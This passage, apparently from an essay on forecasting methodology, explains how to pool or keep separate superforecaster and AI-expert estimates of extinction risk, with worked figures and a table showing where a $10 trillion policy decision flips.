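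Combining the results would have weakened his case. With 3 to 1 weights, the annual extinction risk in his model's dangerous period is:

0.75 × 0.00016% + 0.25 × 0.02286% ≈ 0.0058%

The experts' estimate, which gets a quarter of the weight, accounts for 98% of that. Faster science would be harmful if humanity's future were worth more than about 480 years of present wellbeing. That threshold is much closer to the experts' 95 years than to the superforecasters' 19,000. Clancy also thought that faster science might add no extinction risk even if the experts were right, and allowing for this raises the threshold to roughly 2,000 years. He acknowledged that large losses in an unlikely case could dominate the decision, so his view that extinction risk shouldn't drive science policy depends on more than the superforecasters probably being right.

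Keeping the results separate helps when the sources disagree about why the risk is high or low. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk if the experts are right, but only a fiftieth if the superforecasters are right, because they expect governments to act anyway. With 3 to 1 weights and 8 billion people alive, averaging the benefits under each view gives about 6.5 million expected lives saved. Multiplying the pooled risk by the average share removed gives only 3.3 million, because that method ignores that the rule removes a larger share of the risk when the risk is higher.

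Other researchers have also combined some forecasts and kept others separate. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes separate medians for superforecasters and experts, but summarises the forecasts of its four AI models with a single median. Rosenberg and colleagues pooled opposing forecasters' odds on the cruxes, but not their estimates of catastrophe.

An analyst can report both the separate results and the pooled result. The table shows both for the $10 trillion measure discussed earlier, under the same assumptions.

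| Estimate used | Risk of extinction | Benefit | Worth $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | $3 trillion | No |
| Linear pool, 3 to 1 for superforecasters | 1.04% | $8 trillion | No |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1.69% | $14 trillion | Yes |
| AI experts | 3% | $24 trillion | Yes |

The decision changes when the experts' weight reaches 33%. A reader who disagrees with the analyst's weights can use that figure to come to a different decision without redoing the analysis.
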